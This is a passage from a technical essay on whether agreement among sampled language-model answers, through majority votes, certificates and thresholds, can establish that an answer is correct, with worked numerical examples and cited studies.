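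The certificate guarantees, with an error probability of at most ε, that the leader is the model's modal answer, but not that this answer is correct. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) states this explicitly. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan call the mode the best "model-relative" prediction. They count an error whenever the chosen answer differs from another sample from the same model, so their error measure does not depend on the correct answer.

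A wrong answer can even be easier to certify than a right one. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan estimate the number of samples needed as roughly

2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² × log(1/ε),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two leading answers. At ε = 0.05, a wrong answer that the model gives 95% of the time needs about 7 samples. A right answer that it gives 55% of the time needs about 600. A developer who stops at 100 samples would certify the first and give up on the second.

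On open-ended questions, the certificate may not appear even when the modal answer is well ahead of each rival, because it must also beat the combined total of all answers outside the top few. *CITE* (2026) reports settings in which the modal answer had only 20–30% of the probability and thousands of other answers shared the rest. The paper's test checks only whether one answer is the unique mode.

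The guarantee also depends on independent draws. *Realized versus Population Reliability* points out that dependence between samples disrupts the property that keeps the score from rising without cause. If all samples continue a shared beginning, for instance, the method certifies the answer most likely after that beginning. In the earlier example, a flawed beginning occurred in 40% of runs, and 85% of its completions were wrong. In those runs, the method would usually certify the wrong answer, even though samples drawn from scratch favor the right one.

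### Requiring more than a majority

A developer who worries about wrong verdicts may demand more than a bare majority, such as 80% of the votes. On a yes-or-no question, suppose the system accepts whichever answer reaches a share τ and otherwise gives no answer. As the number of samples grows, the shares settle at *θ* for the correct answer and 1 − *θ* for the wrong one. The system then answers

- correctly on questions with *θ* above τ;
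- wrongly on questions with *θ* below 1 − τ;
- not at all on those in between.

List proved the corresponding result for juries. If *p* is below the required share, the probability that a large jury reaches that share for the correct verdict goes to 0, even when *p* is above one half. By contrast, a required *lead* of 12 votes makes little difference in a large jury, because the expected margin grows in proportion to the number of voters, and any *p* above one half eventually produces that lead. List therefore recommended requiring a margin rather than a share for juries of known accuracy. For samples whose *θ* is unknown, a required share has the advantage of selecting questions by how strongly the model leans toward one answer.

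Whether this selection is worthwhile depends on the distribution of *θ*. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's six-value example, a majority vote over many samples is right on 65% of the questions. If the system answers only when the winning share is at least 70%, it gets 30% of the questions right and 15% wrong, and leaves 55% unanswered. Its accuracy on the questions it answers is only 67%.

Li and Hai studied such thresholds using approve-or-reject votes on factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, code, and the truth of answers to questions. Suppose a model approves good proposals with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.25, and the hidden scores behind the votes have a correlation of 0.6, about the average Li and Hai measured between open models from different families. By their formula for very large panels, raising the required share of approvals from 50% to 80% would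 cut the panel's approval rate from 19% to 6% for bad proposals and from 86% to 66% for good ones.

The best threshold therefore depends on how harmful each kind of error is. On held-out test questions, choosing the threshold this way lowered the expected loss by 15.7% compared with simple majority voting. Wrongly treating the votes as independent still achieved more than four fifths of that improvement, and modeling their correlations added the rest.

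Li and Hai's 174,384 votes come from 28 models, and most of their panels mix models, so these gains are weak evidence about samples from one model. Their data also include three samples per question from each model at temperature 0.7. The median correlation between the hidden scores of two such samples was 1.00, and taking the majority of three barely changed the loss. These models apparently had a *θ* close to 0 or 1 on most questions. If so, the choice of threshold makes little difference, because almost every vote is unanimous or nearly so.

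### Why the votes alone cannot verify an answer

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that, when errors are correlated, no rule based only on a model's internal signals can reliably tell a unanimous correct answer from a unanimous wrong one. For rules that use only the votes, this holds even without correlated errors.

If a model answers "yes" to a question with probability 0.95, as in the earlier example, then *θ* is 0.95 if "yes" is correct and 0.05 if "no" is. The votes have the same distribution in both cases, because changing the correct answer does not change the model. Any rule that turns votes into a verdict therefore returns "yes" with the same probability, *u*, in both. The rule is right with probability *u* if "yes" is correct and 1 − *u* if "no" is, so the average of its accuracies in the two cases is 1/2, the same as for a coin toss. This holds whether the rule follows the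 majority, follows the minority or weights the votes, and for any number of independent samples.

Signals other than votes could in principle break the tie. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested one rule, called Surprisingly Popular, that also asks voters to predict how others will vote, then picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted. It can find the right answer even when only a minority know it. Suppose 80% of people wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect nearly everyone to agree. The 20% who know that it is Harrisburg expect most people to get it wrong. If people predict 92% support for Philadelphia on average, its actual 80% is lower than predicted, so the rule picks Harrisburg.

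With language models, the signal did not point in a consistent direction. On the 35 expert questions, doing the opposite of what the rule recommended was right 80% of the time, while on the other sets it was right about as often as chance. The expert set is small, but a rule that has to be reversed on some questions is useless until we know which ones, and finding that out requires knowing some correct answers.

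### What labeled questions add

The argument shows that no voting rule works for every possible truth. Agreement may still be good evidence for a particular model on a particular kind of question, if someone has checked how often the agreed answers are right. Suppose a developer has 400 questions with known answers, draws ten samples on each, and finds 240 unanimous votes, 216 of them right. The estimated accuracy of a unanimous vote is 0.90, give or take about four percentage points. This estimate doesn't assume that the samples are independent or require estimating *θ* on any question.

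The estimate applies to new questions only if they resemble the labeled ones. Li and Hai tested a more elaborate version of this inference by estimating approval rates and correlations on the odd-numbered items of each benchmark, then using them to predict the panels' losses on the even-numbered items. The predictions accounted for about 97% of the variation in loss, compared with 84% for predictions that assumed independence. However, both halves came from the same benchmarks, so the test was about as favorable as possible.

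A change in the mix of questions is hard to notice from the votes. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* warns that a labeled set made up mostly of questions with a correct mode can hide a group whose mode is wrong. If *θ* is 0.05 on 2% of the labeled questions and 0.95 on the rest, a unanimous vote of ten samples is right 98% of the time. If questions with *θ* = 0.05 make up 20% of what users ask, a unanimous vote is right only 80% of the time, but unanimous votes are just as common as before.

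Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that models' answers to 500 MATH problems were less concentrated on the harder ones, which they take as a sign that models "know when they do not know". This is some evidence that agreement is informative in mathematics. But difficulty is only a rough guide to correctness, and a general trend does not identify the few problems on which a model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

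Voting cannot remove all error, even with perfect knowledge of the population. Li and Hai prove this for their model of panels, and the same reasoning applies to samples. A very large vote reveals only the model's probability of saying "yes". If two questions share that probability but have opposite correct answers, every rule must treat them alike. In the example with *θ* at 0.95 and 0.05, the best possible rule still errs on 10% of the questions.

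### Agreement as a label

When people use the vote to replace missing labels, as in test-time reinforcement learning, keeping only the questions with unanimous votes is a natural precaution. In the example with *θ* at 0.95 and 0.05, ten samples per question would leave 60% of the questions with a label, and one in ten of those labels would be wrong. Fifty samples would leave only 8% with a label, and one in ten would still be wrong. If *θ* were 0 on the misleading questions instead, most of the labels from fifty samples would be wrong.

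Checking some of the labels by other means is a better use of effort than drawing more samples. The checked cases should be chosen at random from the unanimous ones, because picking out suspicious cases measures the error rate only among those cases. If an expert checks 300 of them and finds no errors, the error rate among unanimous labels is below 1% with 95% confidence. If 30 are wrong, more sampling will not help, and the developer needs a different source of evidence, such as a calculation, a document or a test.

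Training a model on its own majority vote also changes what later agreement means. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan show that this kind of training multiplies the odds of the modal answer by some factor, which makes the answer easier to certify. For example, an answer with probability 0.6 has odds of 1.5 to 1. If training multiplies those odds by four, the probability rises to 0.86, and the expected number of samples needed to certify the answer falls from about 150 to about 12. This happens whether the answer is right or wrong. The accuracy of unanimous votes measured before training therefore no longer applies, and the developer has to measure it again on a fresh selection.
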